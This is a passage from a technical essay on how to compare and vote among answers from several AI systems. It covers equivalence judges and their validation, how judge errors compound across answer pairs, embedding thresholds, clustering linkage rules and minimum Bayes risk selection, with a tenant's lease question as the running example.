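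They tested both methods on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, where a rule-based program could supply the correct marks. They used Scott's pi to measure agreement with those marks, with zero meaning chance-level agreement and one meaning perfect agreement. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without a reference answer and 0.98 with one. Qwen3-1.7B, which is several hundred times smaller, scored 0.97 with a reference, so a small model that only has to compare answers can judge better than a very large one that has no reference.

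The result also held for answers in ordinary language. Chandak and colleagues manually marked 800 responses from four leading models on each of two question sets, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, keeping only questions specific enough to have one right answer. Recent models that matched answers to a reference agreed with a human marker about as well as a second human did. Judges without a reference did worse, and over 80% of the strongest one's errors were wrong answers it accepted. The human markers also worked from the reference, which may favour judges that do the same, but the MATH result does not have this weakness.

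A judge in a vote compares two texts, which is the easier of the two tasks that Chandak and colleagues studied. However, their matchers always compared an answer with one known to be right, which was usually short. In a vote, two systems may give long answers that are both wrong, or right answers to a question that has several. The figure of 0.98 is therefore not a reliable estimate of how well a judge would group the lease answers.

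### Checking a judge against people

Hashemi Rad and colleagues checked their judge on 100 pairs of descriptions, of which it had called 50 equivalent and 50 different. Two annotators who had not worked on the paper received the full rubric and labelled every pair without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 91% of the pairs on average, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.820. Kappa corrects agreement for the amount that chance alone would produce:

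$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose that an annotator calls a share *h* of the pairs equivalent. The judge calls half of them equivalent, so if the two labelled independently they would agree on 0.5*h* + 0.5(1 − *h*) of the pairs. This equals 0.5 whatever *h* is. The result is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.91 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.82$$

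In other words, the judge achieved 82% of the possible improvement over chance.

Another check in the same paper shows why the correction matters. Two models screened 356 pairs of customer requests for whether they made a coherent conversation, and a person reviewed all of them. The models accepted 354 pairs and the person accepted 353, and they disagreed on one. Agreement was 99.72%, but kappa was only 0.799, slightly lower than for the judge with 91% agreement, because two reviewers who accept almost every pair would agree about 98.6% of the time by chance.

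A sample with equal numbers of "equivalent" and "different" verdicts makes good use of the annotators' time and shows how often people agree with each verdict. It doesn't directly show the judge's miss rate in use, which is the share of truly equivalent pairs that the judge calls different, because that rate also depends on how often the judge gives each verdict.

For example, suppose the nine disagreements consist of four wrong verdicts of "equivalent" and five wrong verdicts of "different". The sample then contains 51 truly equivalent pairs, of which the judge identified 46 and missed five, or about 10%. Suppose the same judge then examines 1,000 pairs and calls 100 of them equivalent. If each type of verdict is wrong as often as before, 92 of those 100 pairs are truly equivalent, and so are 90 of the 900 it called different. The judge has missed 90 of 182 equivalent pairs, or 49%. If it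 had called 900 pairs equivalent instead, it would have missed 10 of 838, or about 1%.

Systems answering an open-ended question may well give mostly different answers, so the 49% case is more relevant. The remedy is to record how often the judge gives each verdict in real use and weight the sample results accordingly.

Validation samples can also leave out one of the verdicts. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), five annotators checked 1,072 pairs of questions that an automatic procedure had accepted as asking the same thing. They agreed with it on 96.9% to 98.0% of the pairs, depending on the question set, which puts false merges at 2% to 3% of the accepted pairs. The annotators did not see the rejected pairs, so the check could not measure false splits. The results also concern rewordings of one question, which are probably easier to compare than answers from different systems.

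*KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, compares its judge, GPT-5, with a program instead of people. For questions with whole-number answers, the two gave the same verdict on 99.31% of 70,431 responses. The judge was more lenient than the program in 351 of the 483 disagreements and stricter in 132, although *KCSAT-ML* concludes that the judge has no systematic tendency. The comparison excludes about a quarter of the responses to these questions because the program could not extract an answer from them. A judge is most useful for oddly worded responses, and it may also make the most mistakes on them.

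Judges that sort a whole set of answers at once are harder to validate. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), a judge reads five responses to a question about an image and gives a confidence score based on how many agree in meaning. Two annotators scored 100 such lists and settled their differences by discussion. The judge matched their score exactly for 66% of the lists and was within one point for 91%. Weighted kappa, which penalises near misses less than large errors, was 0.79. The 66% is less poor than it sounds, because five responses make ten pairs, and ten independent verdicts would all be right 66% of the time if each were right about 96% of the time. But two different groupings can produce the same score, so the judge may have grouped the responses correctly less often than it scored them correctly.

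A judge's measured agreement with people also depends on which annotator it is compared with. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) concerns a related task, in which judges decide whether a source supports a claim. GPT-5.2 agreed with one annotator on 94.1% of claims and with another on 82.4%. The two annotators labelled different samples, which may explain part of the gap, but they agreed on only 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labelled. These figures are not enough to determine whether a judge that agrees with one annotator 90% of the time is worse than a person.

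### How errors add up over many pairs

Validation usually measures a judge's accuracy on single pairs of answers, but a vote depends on many pairs. *N* answers make *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten answers make 45. If a judge is right on 95% of pairs and its errors are independent, the chance that all 45 verdicts are right is 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10%. On average, it will get 2.25 wrong.

| Answers | Pairs | All verdicts right at 91% accuracy | At 95% | At 99% |
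|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75% | 86% | 97% |
| 5 | 10 | 39% | 60% | 90% |
| 10 | 45 | 1.4% | 10% | 64% |
| 20 | 190 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 15% |

To have a 90% chance of getting all 45 pairs right, the judge would need to be right on almost 99.8% of pairs. With an accuracy of 91%, as in *TACT-Bench*, it would get all ten pairs of lease answers right only 39% of the time.

These figures are probably too pessimistic, because a judge's errors are unlikely to be independent. One ambiguous answer can cause mistakes in several of its nine comparisons, while the other pairs are easy to judge. At the same average accuracy, errors that occur together leave more sets of answers with no errors. Many errors also leave the largest cluster unchanged, though a false merge can produce a largest cluster that the answers do not support.

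Kuhn and colleagues compared each new answer with only one member of each existing cluster, which reduces the number of verdicts. If ten answers all mean the same thing, this takes nine comparisons instead of 45, and a judge with 95% accuracy gets all nine right 63% of the time. If all ten differ, it still takes 45. The shortcut also removes a useful warning, because the judge gives no verdicts on the pairs it skips.

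When a judge does compare every pair, its verdicts can contradict one another. For example, it may match A with B and B with E, but not A with E. At least one of the three verdicts must then be wrong, which can be detected without human labels. Suppose again that the judge is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent. If three answers are equivalent, a contradiction occurs when the judge makes exactly one mistake, which has a probability of 3 × 0.95² × 0.05, or about 13.5%.

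Contradictions are a poorer guide to false merges. If three answers all differ and the judge wrongly matches one pair, the result looks like an ordinary cluster of two. A contradiction appears only if the judge wrongly matches exactly two of the three pairs, which happens about 0.7% of the time. A judge may therefore be inaccurate even if it produces few contradictions, although many contradictions do prove that it is inaccurate.

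One response to a contradiction is to show the judge all three answers and its earlier explanations, and ask it to reconsider. Another is to send only those answers to a person, which takes far less work than reviewing all 45 pairs by hand. Sorting the whole set in one call avoids contradictions, but it also hides the judge's uncertainty about particular pairs. A compromise is to sort the set in one call and then check a few pairs separately.

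### Biases and remedies

Researchers have found several biases in language models that choose the better of two replies. Aguirre and colleagues list a preference for replies in certain positions, for longer replies and possibly for replies from the judge's own model family. As remedies, they list swapping the replies' positions, having the judge reason step by step and giving it a reference answer. An equivalence judge does not pick a winner, so these biases may be weaker or take a different form.

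A judge shows an order effect if it matches A with B but not B with A. Running each comparison in both orders reveals this, but takes 90 calls for ten answers instead of 45. Deciding how to count pairs with conflicting verdicts is harder. Suppose the judge makes 5% false merges and 5% false splits, with independent errors in the two orders. Counting conflicting pairs as different lowers false merges to 0.25% but raises false splits to 9.75%. Counting them as equivalent has the reverse effect. In practice, both verdicts come from the same model and will often share the same mistake, so both effects will be smaller.

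A judge's opinion about the right answer can also affect its verdict. A judge that compares "Lyon" and "Nice" as replies to "Name a city in France" may call them equivalent because both are correct. It could also call two similar answers different because it thinks only one of them is right. *CorpusQA* tries to prevent this directly by telling the judge not to solve the problem, but does not measure how well the instruction works.

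The clearest measured improvement comes from changing the judge's task, as Chandak and colleagues did by giving it a reference answer. Without a reference, the person running a vote can still change the task by asking the judge only whether two answers match, and deciding later which is right.

A model that judges its own answers raises a similar concern. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), each model tested also judges its own answers, with the same random sampling settings it used to write them. The paper lists this as a limitation and notes that a stronger outside judge could change the measured accuracy. Random sampling is also a problem because the same pair of answers may get a different verdict on another run. Chandak and colleagues turned it off and found no sign that DeepSeek-V3, Llama-4-Scout or Qwen3-4B favoured its own answers when matching them to a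 reference. For a vote, it is still safer to use a judge that wrote none of the answers, because a judge that prefers its own wording could wrongly group other answers with its own.

Long answers are harder to judge because they contain more that could match another answer. Bulian and colleagues found that their classifier generally accepted answers with extra detail, such as a more precise date, even when the available text did not support the detail. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could get the judge to wrongly accept a vague answer or one that lists several possibilities. A reply such as "Yes in most cases, but no if the contract or the landlord forbids it" could match both A and D, and so join two clusters that contradict each other.

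Leniency also varies between judges. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Grok 4.1 Fast passed 14 claims that one annotator had found unsupported but rejected only six that the annotator had accepted. For the other annotator, the figures were seven and three. A strict rubric such as the one in *TACT-Bench* addresses leniency towards added facts by ruling out a match whenever there is a new fact, however much the two texts share. Hashemi Rad and colleagues did not test the judge without the rubric, so the rubric's effect is unknown.

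Some judges have accepted replies without any content. An ordinary program can remove empty replies before the comparison, but a fluent refusal or a restatement of the question is harder to detect. Including a few such replies in the validation sample, along with long answers that cover several possibilities, would show whether a particular judge accepts them.

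## How close is close enough

An equivalence judge returns yes or no, but a comparator that uses embeddings returns a number. Someone then has to choose a tolerance threshold, which is the distance or similarity at which two answers start to count as the same.

The main reason to accept this complication is speed. In *GCoT-Decoding*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had small models write several answers to each question and then combined them. Grouping the answers by their embeddings took an extra 0.2 seconds per question, while having a language model combine them took 8.3 seconds. On questions about supplied passages, one model's final response contained the reference answer 54.6% of the time with embeddings and 55.8% with the language model. Taking the single most confident answer, without grouping, reached 41.9%.

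### Voters that allow for small differences

*A theoretical investigation of generalized voters for redundant systems* (Lorczak, Caglayan and Eckhardt, 1989) describes four voters for the inexact voting that engineers use with numbers. According to Torres-Pomales, these voters treat the outputs of redundant programs as points in a metric space, which is a set where the distance between any two members is defined and follows a few standard rules.

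- The formalized majority voter looks for outputs that agree within the tolerance and make up more than half of the total. It returns one of them.
- The formalized plurality voter sorts all the outputs into groups and returns a member of the largest group.
- The generalized median voter removes the two outputs that are farthest apart, and repeats this until only one is left.
- The weighted-average voter multiplies each output by a weight, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the weights.

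These voters can give completely different results for the same outputs. Suppose five programs return 5.0, 5.1, 7.0, 9.0 and 12.0, and the tolerance is 0.3.

| Voter | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Formalized majority | The largest group has two of the five outputs | No result |
| Formalized plurality | The largest group is 5.0 and 5.1 | 5.0 or 5.1 |
| Generalized median | Remove 5.0 and 12.0, then 5.1 and 9.0 | 7.0 |
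| Weighted average, equal weights | 38.1 divided by 5 | 7.62 |

The median voter returns 7.0, although no other program came close to that value, because its procedure never uses the threshold.

Better weights can reduce the influence of outliers. Latif-Shabgahi, Hirst and Bennett, in *A Novel Family of Weighted Average Voters for Fault-Tolerant Computer Control Systems*, replaced the sharp cut-off with a score for how well two outputs agree:

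$$s = \frac{1}{1 + (d/a)^q}$$

Here *d* is the distance between the outputs, *a* is the distance at which the score falls to one half, and *q* controls how steeply it falls. Each output's weight is its average score with the others. With *a* = 0.3 and *q* = 2, the five outputs above have a weighted average of about 5.27, because 9.0 and 12.0 now count for very little. A very large *q* turns the score back into a hard threshold. In simulations with three inputs, the most gradual version, with *q* = 1, gave correct outputs most often, but it treats even very different inputs as agreeing a little.

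Three of the four voters also work on text. The majority, plurality and median voters need only a distance between each pair of answers, and they always return an answer that some system wrote. Averaging does not work, because the average of several embeddings is a point with no sentence attached. Even for numbers, Karimi, Zarafshan and colleagues (2012) note in *Exact Parallel Plurality Voting Algorithm for Totally Ordered Object Space Fault-Tolerant Systems* that many safety-critical systems favour voters that select an output over those that blend several. The agreement scores are still useful for text, because the answer with the highest average score is a medoid.

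The median voter assumes an odd number of answers because, as Karimi and colleagues point out, an even number would leave a final pair with no way to choose between them. It always returns a majority answer if more than half of the answers form a group and every answer outside the group is farther from each member than any two members are from each other. As long as an outside answer remains, the farthest pair must include at least one, so each removal takes at most one member of the group and the outside answers run out first. Without such a majority, the median voter may return a compromise that no other system supports, such as "It depends on the lease" when the other systems are split between yes and no.

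### When a distance is a metric

For a distance *d* to be a metric, four conditions must hold for any points *x*, *y* and *z*:

1. *d*(*x*, *y*) is never negative.
2. *d*(*x*, *y*) is zero exactly when *x* and *y* are the same point.
3. *d*(*x*, *y*) equals *d*(*y*, *x*).
4. *d*(*x*, *z*) is at most *d*(*x*, *y*) + *d*(*y*, *z*). This is the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route.

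The difference between two numbers meets all four conditions, but distances between texts often don't. For example, an embedding model that ignores capital letters gives "Polish" and "polish" the same embedding, so two different words have a distance of zero. A judge that matches A with B but not B with A breaks the third condition.

The most common measure for embeddings breaks the fourth. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Programs often turn it into a distance by subtracting it from one. Take three embeddings in a plane, at angles of 0, 20 and 40 degrees. The distances between neighbours and between the two ends are

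$$1 - \cos 20^\circ \approx 0.060, \qquad 1 - \cos 40^\circ \approx 0.234$$

The two cosine distances through the middle embedding add up to 0.060 + 0.060, or about 0.12, roughly half the direct distance of 0.234, so cosine distance violates the triangle inequality. The angle itself satisfies the inequality in any number of dimensions, and in this example 20° + 20° = 40°.

Cosine similarity and angle work equally well for comparing a single pair of answers, since a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 is the same test as an angle of at most 25.8 degrees. The choice matters when we infer one distance from others. If two answers are each within 25.8 degrees of a third, they are at most 51.7 degrees apart. We can't add distances this way if we measure them as one minus cosine, because two answers that are each within 0.1 of a third can be as much as 0.38 apart, which is more than the sum of 0.2.

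The choice between angles and cosines also matters when a grouping rule averages distances. Angles of 10 and 41 degrees average 25.5 degrees, which is just inside the tolerance, but their cosines average 0.87, which is outside it.

### Chains of near matches

Even with a proper metric, "within tolerance" is not transitive. Two answers that each match a third can be up to twice the tolerance apart. *Voting with Dynamic Threshold Values for Real-Time Fault Tolerant Control Systems* (Latif-Shabgahi, Tokhi and Taghvaei, 2005) includes an example with outputs of 6, 6.5 and 7 and a threshold of 0.6. The 6.5 matches both other outputs, but they do not match each other. The paper's majority voter returned 6.5, which seems sensible.

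A plurality voter has more trouble with such cases because it has to put every output in exactly one group. The threshold alone does not determine whether 6.5 belongs with 6, with 7 or with both, so the voter needs a further rule. Luo and colleagues use a greedy one, which assigns each answer in turn and never revises an assignment. It follows the same steps as Kuhn and colleagues' clustering, but uses cosine similarity in place of two-way entailment. Each cluster's first member serves as its representative, and an answer joins the first cluster whose representative it matches with a similarity of at least 0.8. The method then adds up the confidence scores in each cluster and returns the representative of the cluster with the highest total.

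As with the lease answers, the result can depend on which answer comes first. For the earlier answers at 0, 20 and 40 degrees, a threshold of 0.9 allows a gap of up to 25.8 degrees. If the middle answer comes first, both others are close enough to join it, and all three form one cluster. If an end answer comes first, the middle one joins it and the other end answer is left alone.

The reading order can decide a vote. Suppose two other systems give the same rival answer, far from these three, and each answer counts as one vote. If the middle answer is read before both ends, the three answers win 3–2. Otherwise they split, which gives a 2–2 tie with one answer left over. If ties go to the cluster that formed first, the rival answer wins in 32 of the 120 possible reading orders of the same five answers.

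Always reading the systems in the same order makes the effect of order harder to see but doesn't remove it. The first system's answer always becomes the centre of a cluster, which gives that system more influence than the others. Shuffling and regrouping the answers several times would show whether the winner depends on the order.

The greedy rule also puts an answer in the first suitable cluster, even if a later one is closer. At a threshold of 0.8, or about 37 degrees, representatives at 0 and 40 degrees form separate clusters. If the cluster at 0 degrees came first, an answer at 35 degrees joins that cluster, although the answer is only 5 degrees from the other representative.

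Luo and colleagues choose the answer with the highest total confidence score, rather than the one with the most votes. The score reflects how much more probability the model gave each word of the answer than the next most likely word, and answers with longer reasoning get more weight. In one example, a model had to name the category to which three conflicts belong. Three of its answers were versions of "diplomatic initiatives", with scores of 0.22, 0.18 and 0.09. One answer, "historical wars", was correct and scored 0.81. Even grouped together, the wrong answers total only 0.49, so the correct answer wins despite being outnumbered three to one. Scores from different systems may not be comparable, so this method is easier to justify for samples from one model.

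### Single and complete linkage

Linkage rules depend much less on reading order because they consider all the distances before grouping anything. They start with each answer in its own cluster and repeatedly merge the two closest clusters until no two are close enough to merge. The rules differ in how they measure the distance between clusters.

Single linkage measures the distance between two clusters by their closest members, so two answers end up together whenever a chain of matches connects them. Complete linkage uses the farthest members, so every pair in a finished cluster is within the tolerance. Average linkage, which Ahmed and Elafifi used, falls between the two.

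| Grouping rule | Groups at a cosine threshold of 0.9 | Vote against two identical rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, middle answer first | 0°, 20°, 40° | 3–2 |
| Greedy, end answer first | Two together, one alone | 2–2 tie |
| Single linkage | 0°, 20°, 40° | 3–2 |
| Complete linkage | Two together, one alone | 2–2 tie |
| Average linkage | Two together, one alone | 2–2 tie |

Complete linkage still has to make an arbitrary choice here, because the middle answer is equally close to both ends. Real embeddings rarely produce exact ties.

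Single linkage can put opposite answers in the same cluster if a chain of similar answers connects them. "Yes", "Yes, in most cases", "It depends on the contract", "Not in most cases" and "No" could each be close enough to the next to form such a chain. Complete linkage would prevent this, but it can split a large group of equivalent answers because of one unusually worded member.

Xu and Ounis (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, found this kind of chaining in their own software. In their protocol, a group of AI agents records a shared conclusion only if enough of their answers are close in meaning. They defined a group as needing a central answer within 0.65 radians (about 37 degrees) of every other member. The software instead accepted any group connected by a chain of matches, which amounts to single linkage. Of the 73 groups it accepted in the main test, five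 had no such central answer.

The mistake did little harm in practice. The two most distant answers in any accepted group were 0.964 radians apart, while the definition would have allowed up to 1.30. But the guarantee was much weaker, because a chain of five answers can span four steps of 0.65 radians, or 149 degrees in total, and a chain of six or more can reach the opposite direction. Adding more supporting answers would therefore weaken it further. Xu and Ounis recommend requiring a central answer. When they reran the test with that requirement, the main results hardly changed.

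Grouping answers around a central one is a reasonable compromise between the two linkage rules. It keeps any two members within twice the tolerance of each other without requiring every pair to match. To avoid the order problem, a program can try each answer as the centre and keep the one with the most other answers within the tolerance. For the answers at 0, 20 and 40 degrees, this always finds the middle one.

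### Setting the threshold

Latif-Shabgahi, Tokhi and Taghvaei write that there is no analytical way to set a voting threshold, and that most designers rely on rules of thumb and their knowledge of the application. Karimi and colleagues restricted their own voting algorithm to exact matches, partly to avoid the complications of choosing a threshold. With text, exact matching is rarely an option, but people can label examples:

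1. Collect pairs of answers from the systems and the kinds of question that the comparator will face.
2. Have people label each pair as the same or different, by a standard that suits the purpose.
3. Compute the distance between the two answers in each pair.
4. For each possible threshold, count the false merges among the "different" pairs and the false splits among the "same" pairs.
5. Choose the threshold with the lowest total cost, and check it on new pairs.

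If a false merge costs *c*ₘ and a false split costs *c*ₛ, the total cost at a threshold *t* is

$$C(t) = c_m M(t) + c_s S(t)$$

where *M*(*t*) and *S*(*t*) are the numbers of false merges and false splits. The table uses invented figures for 100 pairs of each kind to show how much the costs matter.

| Threshold | False splits | False merges | Cost if both errors cost 1 | Cost if a false merge costs 5 | Cost if a false split costs 5 |
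|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 40 | 2 | 42 | 50 | 202 |
| 30° | 22 | 6 | 28 | 52 | 116 |
| 40° | 10 | 20 | 30 | 110 | 70 |
| 50° | 4 | 35 | 39 | 179 | 55 |

The best threshold is 30 degrees if the errors are equally bad, 20 if false merges are worse and 50 if false splits are worse. The best threshold also depends on how often each kind of pair occurs. If only 100 of every 1,000 real pairs are the same, a threshold of 30 degrees produces 22 false splits and 54 false merges, while a threshold of 20 degrees produces 40 false splits and 18 false merges. The 20-degree threshold then makes fewer errors in total, so it is better even if the errors are equally bad.

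The harm from each error depends on how the system uses the vote. A false merge counts different answers as the same. If the comparator merges lease answers A and E, the tenant may receive A with two votes behind it and never hear about the fee. A false split separates answers that agree. This may make the system abstain unnecessarily, which takes up a person's time, or it may let a smaller group win because the larger one was divided. A system that can refer hard cases to a person can usually use a stricter threshold than one that always has to answer.

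Engineers weigh the same two errors when they set the tolerance for a voter in a flight controller. If the tolerance is too large, faulty outputs contribute to the result, and if it is too small, the voter discards acceptable outputs. Latif-Shabgahi, Tokhi and Taghvaei recommend a small tolerance for critical stages such as take-off and landing.

The best threshold for single pairs may be a poor one for a whole vote. Suppose five answers share one meaning and five share another. Under single linkage, a false merge in any of the 25 pairs that take one answer from each group can join the two groups. If 2% of such pairs are false merges and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Complete linkage has the opposite problem. If ten equivalent answers have formed two clusters of five, all 25 cross pairs must match for the clusters to join. With a false-split rate of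 10%, that happens about 7% of the time. Single linkage therefore tends to need a stricter threshold than complete linkage. The safest approach is to label some complete sets of answers as well as single pairs, and choose the threshold that most often produces the right winner.

A threshold also applies only to the embedding model it was chosen for. Another model may place the same two answers closer together or farther apart, so changing the model means repeating the calibration. Small numerical differences matter much less. When Xu and Ounis encoded the same texts again with the same model, individual numbers in the embeddings changed by up to 0.00000036, which can change the verdict only for a pair almost exactly at the threshold.

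### How far apart agents in good faith can be

Labelled pairs can also show that no threshold works well. Xu and Ounis gave agents claims about the climate and some evidence, and asked for a verdict and a written rationale. In each task, eight agents answered in good faith. They all used GPT-4o-mini, but their prompts told them to take different approaches, such as being sceptical or concise. Xu and Ounis measured the angle between each answer's embedding and the centre of the other good-faith answers.

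Across 80 answers to ten tasks, the median distance from the centre was 0.528 radians and the 90th percentile was 0.992. The tolerance was 0.65, so more than a tenth of the agents answering in good faith were too far from the centre to count as agreeing. The reported 90th percentile for all 50 tasks is slightly lower, at 0.94.

Raising the tolerance to 0.992 radians would include nine in ten of these answers, but it would also allow a cosine similarity to the centre as low as 0.55. By the triangle inequality, two accepted answers could then be up to 114 degrees apart. Xu and Ounis also found that distance was a poor way to exclude hostile agents that gave the expected verdict with corrupted reasoning.

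Some of the spread may be real disagreement, which a good comparator should detect, rather than differences in wording. The agents answering in good faith were unanimous on only 40% of the 50 tasks, and the measurement appears to include all of these agents, whatever their verdict.

The protocol could still find agreement, because it needed only five of ten agents with the same verdict to form a group. It found agreement in 74% of rounds under one set of conditions and 72% under another. When the rationales were too far apart, it could record the verdict alone if enough agents shared that verdict and no other had as much support.

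Xu and Ounis then tested whether a tighter output format would bring the answers closer together. They used eight tasks and a new set of agents, so the figures are not directly comparable with those above. Distances are in radians.

| Output format | Median distance | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict and up to 120 words of prose | 0.430 | 0.679 |
| A verdict and fixed fields, with no prose | 0.329 | 0.626 |
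| A short answer of at most six words | 0.020 | 0.435 |

The median fell about twentyfold from the first format to the last, but the 90th percentile fell by only about a third. Most short answers were therefore nearly identical, while some remained far from the rest. Replacing prose with fixed fields made much less difference, even though the fields covered specific points such as the most important piece of evidence and the direction of its effect.

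Part of the improvement probably came from a change of task. For the short format, the agents answered a factual question drawn from the evidence instead of judging the original claim, which may leave less room for disagreement. Xu and Ounis also point out that when answers are nearly identical strings, they can be compared directly, without the embedding. A strict format can make answers easy to compare by removing the free text, but a tenant who needs the conditions of a lease explained would lose that explanation.

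### One threshold for all questions

Latif-Shabgahi, Tokhi and Taghvaei show why a fixed threshold fails even for numbers. With a tolerance of 1, the outputs 1, 2 and 3 agree to the same extent as 120, 121 and 122, although a difference of 1 is large in the first case and trivial in the second. They propose a tolerance that grows with the expected size of the output. In their simulations with three inputs and errors of up to 1, a voter using this tolerance was about 27% more reliable (it returned more correct outputs) and 23% safer (it returned fewer wrong ones) than one with a fixed threshold.

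However, the test favoured the new voter because it counted an output as correct if its distance from the true value was within the voter's own threshold. The fixed threshold was 0.5, while the new voter's adjustable threshold ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. The argument for adjusting the tolerance is still sound, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Text has no obvious equivalent of a number's size. An embedding threshold of 0.9 may suit questions whose answers differ in subject, but it would merge many answers that differ only in a name or a date, as in Hoche and colleagues' pairs about Paris and Madrid. For the lease question, "after the first year" and "after the second year" could have closer embeddings than two wordings of the same rule.

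One option is to scale the tolerance to how far apart the answers to a question are. Xu and Ounis tried a version of this in a related task, distinguishing faithful restatements of a group's conclusion from altered ones. Dividing each distance by the group's spread lowered the AUROC from 0.741 to 0.693. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so scaling may not have hurt, but there is no sign that it helped. In a vote, scaling would also give more tolerance to a group that disagrees widely, when there is most reason to be strict.

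A more practical option is to set a separate threshold for each family of questions, such as names, dates or legal conditions. Xu and Ounis expect real deployments to calibrate this way. Separate thresholds require more labelled pairs, and somebody has to assign new questions to the right family. A single threshold may be good enough within one family if the answers are also similar in length and format.

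Separate thresholds still don't help when the distances for equivalent and different answers overlap within a family. In that case, it makes sense to use two thresholds and send the pairs between them to an equivalence judge. With the invented figures above, the comparator could match every pair within 20 degrees and separate every pair more than 50 degrees apart. That would settle 131 of the 200 pairs, six of them wrongly, and leave 69 for the judge.

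## Choosing one answer from the group

After comparing the answers, a program can return one of them unchanged. This avoids adding new mistakes, and anyone can trace the reply to the system that wrote it. However, the reply can't be better than the best answer in the group. Some methods, such as the one in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026), instead construct an answer that was not in the group.

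### The largest cluster and its representative

The closest equivalent to an ordinary vote is to return an answer from the largest cluster. That answer can be the cluster's first member, its medoid or the member nearest its centre, and the choice matters if the comparator is lenient.

When answers are clustered only by their yes or no, for example, lease answers A, B, C and E form one cluster. The medoid will probably be A or B, because the first-year rule in C and the fee in E make those answers less similar to the others. The chosen answer therefore tends to omit a detail that only one system mentioned, even though that system's vote helped the cluster win.

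A cluster of two answers has no unique medoid, because similarity is the same in both directions and so both answers have the same total. Five systems will often produce clusters of two, so the program needs another rule, such as preferring the more complete answer.

Ties between clusters are also common in small groups. When Chen and colleagues compared their own method with an ordinary vote on eight samples, ties accounted for a notable share of the cases where the two chose different responses. The ordinary vote always took the lowest-numbered of the tied responses. With five systems, a 2–2–1 split is a good reason to ask a sixth system or to abstain, since the order of the answers doesn't indicate which is right. Mistakenly putting equivalent answers in separate clusters can also produce a tie, or let a smaller group win.

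### The medoid and minimum Bayes risk

The medoid rule can also work on the whole group without forming clusters. Each answer *i* gets the score

$$s_i = \sum_{j \neq i} u(i,j)$$

where *u*(*i*, *j*) measures how similar answers *i* and *j* are. The answer with the highest score wins.

Choosing the medoid is a form of minimum Bayes risk decoding. Decoding means choosing an output from those a model could produce, and risk means expected error. The right answer is unknown, but if each submitted answer is equally likely to be right, the one most similar to the rest has the smallest expected error. *Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation* (2023) makes the assumption explicit. Ideally, the error would be averaged over the answers people would give, but their probabilities are unknown, so the method uses the model's probabilities instead. The medoid is therefore a good choice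 only if the submitted answers are a fair guide to the right one.

The idea comes from statistical decision theory, and *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) traces it to Goel and Byrne's 2000 work on speech recognition. A speech recogniser produces several possible transcripts, and the most probable one may not have the fewest expected word errors. Suppose one transcript has a probability of 0.4 and differs from each of two others by four words. The other two have a probability of 0.3 each and differ from each other by one word. The most probable transcript has 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 expected word errors, while each of the others has 0.4 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.9.

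*Segmental Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Goel, Kumar and Byrne, 2004) reports that recognisers of this kind had improved on those that pick the most probable transcript. *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation* (Kumar and Byrne) applies the method to Chinese-to-English translation and tries several measures of error, which compare words, the alignment of words between the two languages, or sentence structure.

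*It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie et al., 2023) shows that several later methods are special cases of minimum Bayes risk, although the papers that introduced them don't mention it. Voting fits the same formula. If *u* is one for identical answers and zero otherwise, an answer's score is the number of other votes for it, and the plurality answer wins. If *u* is one for answers in the same cluster and zero otherwise, a member of the largest cluster wins. The cluster rule therefore rounds every similarity to zero or one, while the medoid rule adds up the unrounded similarities.

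### A vague answer between two camps

Partial similarities can add up to a poor choice. Suppose that two systems tell the tenant "yes, with notice", two say "no, not without the landlord's consent", and the fifth says "it depends on the lease". The similarity is 0.9 within each camp and 0.3 between the camps, and the vague answer has a similarity of 0.65 to each of the others. The scores are

$$s_{\text{vague}} = 4 \times 0.65 = 2.60, \qquad s_{\text{other}} = 0.9 + 0.65 + 2 \times 0.3 = 2.15$$

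The vague answer wins, although no other system gave it. With a threshold of 0.8, the cluster rule would produce a 2–2 tie and leave the vague answer in its own cluster. The tie is more useful because it shows that the systems are evenly divided.

Adding more systems to both camps doesn't solve the problem. With *m* systems in each camp, the vague answer wins if its similarity *v* to the others satisfies

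$$v > \frac{0.9(m-1) + 0.3m}{2m-1}$$

The right-hand side is 0.5 when *m* is 2 and rises towards 0.6 as the camps grow, so a similarity of 0.65 is always enough. The vague answer can also beat a camp with a majority of the votes. If the camps have three and two members, the vague answer scores 3.25 and the larger camp's answers score 3.05. If they have four and two, the larger camp wins by 3.95 to 3.90.

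Sometimes "it depends" is the right answer, for example when the law leaves the matter to the lease. But we can't tell from the score whether an answer correctly describes an open question or resembles the others because it says very little.

Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, show the same failure with real text. A customer has a faulty router, and the prompt asks for either repair steps or a draft email requesting a replacement, but not both. The candidates are two sets of steps, three emails and one reply that mixes steps with an email. The medoid rule picks the mixed reply, which breaks the instruction.

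To measure how common the problem is, Eikema and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter model to build 3,000 sets of responses. Each set contained 25 responses of each type, such as 25 lists and 25 paragraphs. They checked whether the medoid of the whole set was also the medoid of the responses of its own type. This was true for only 36.3% of sets with one common similarity measure and 48.3% with another. The types differed in form, emotion or purpose rather than in their claims, so these figures don't measure how often the rule picks a wrong answer.

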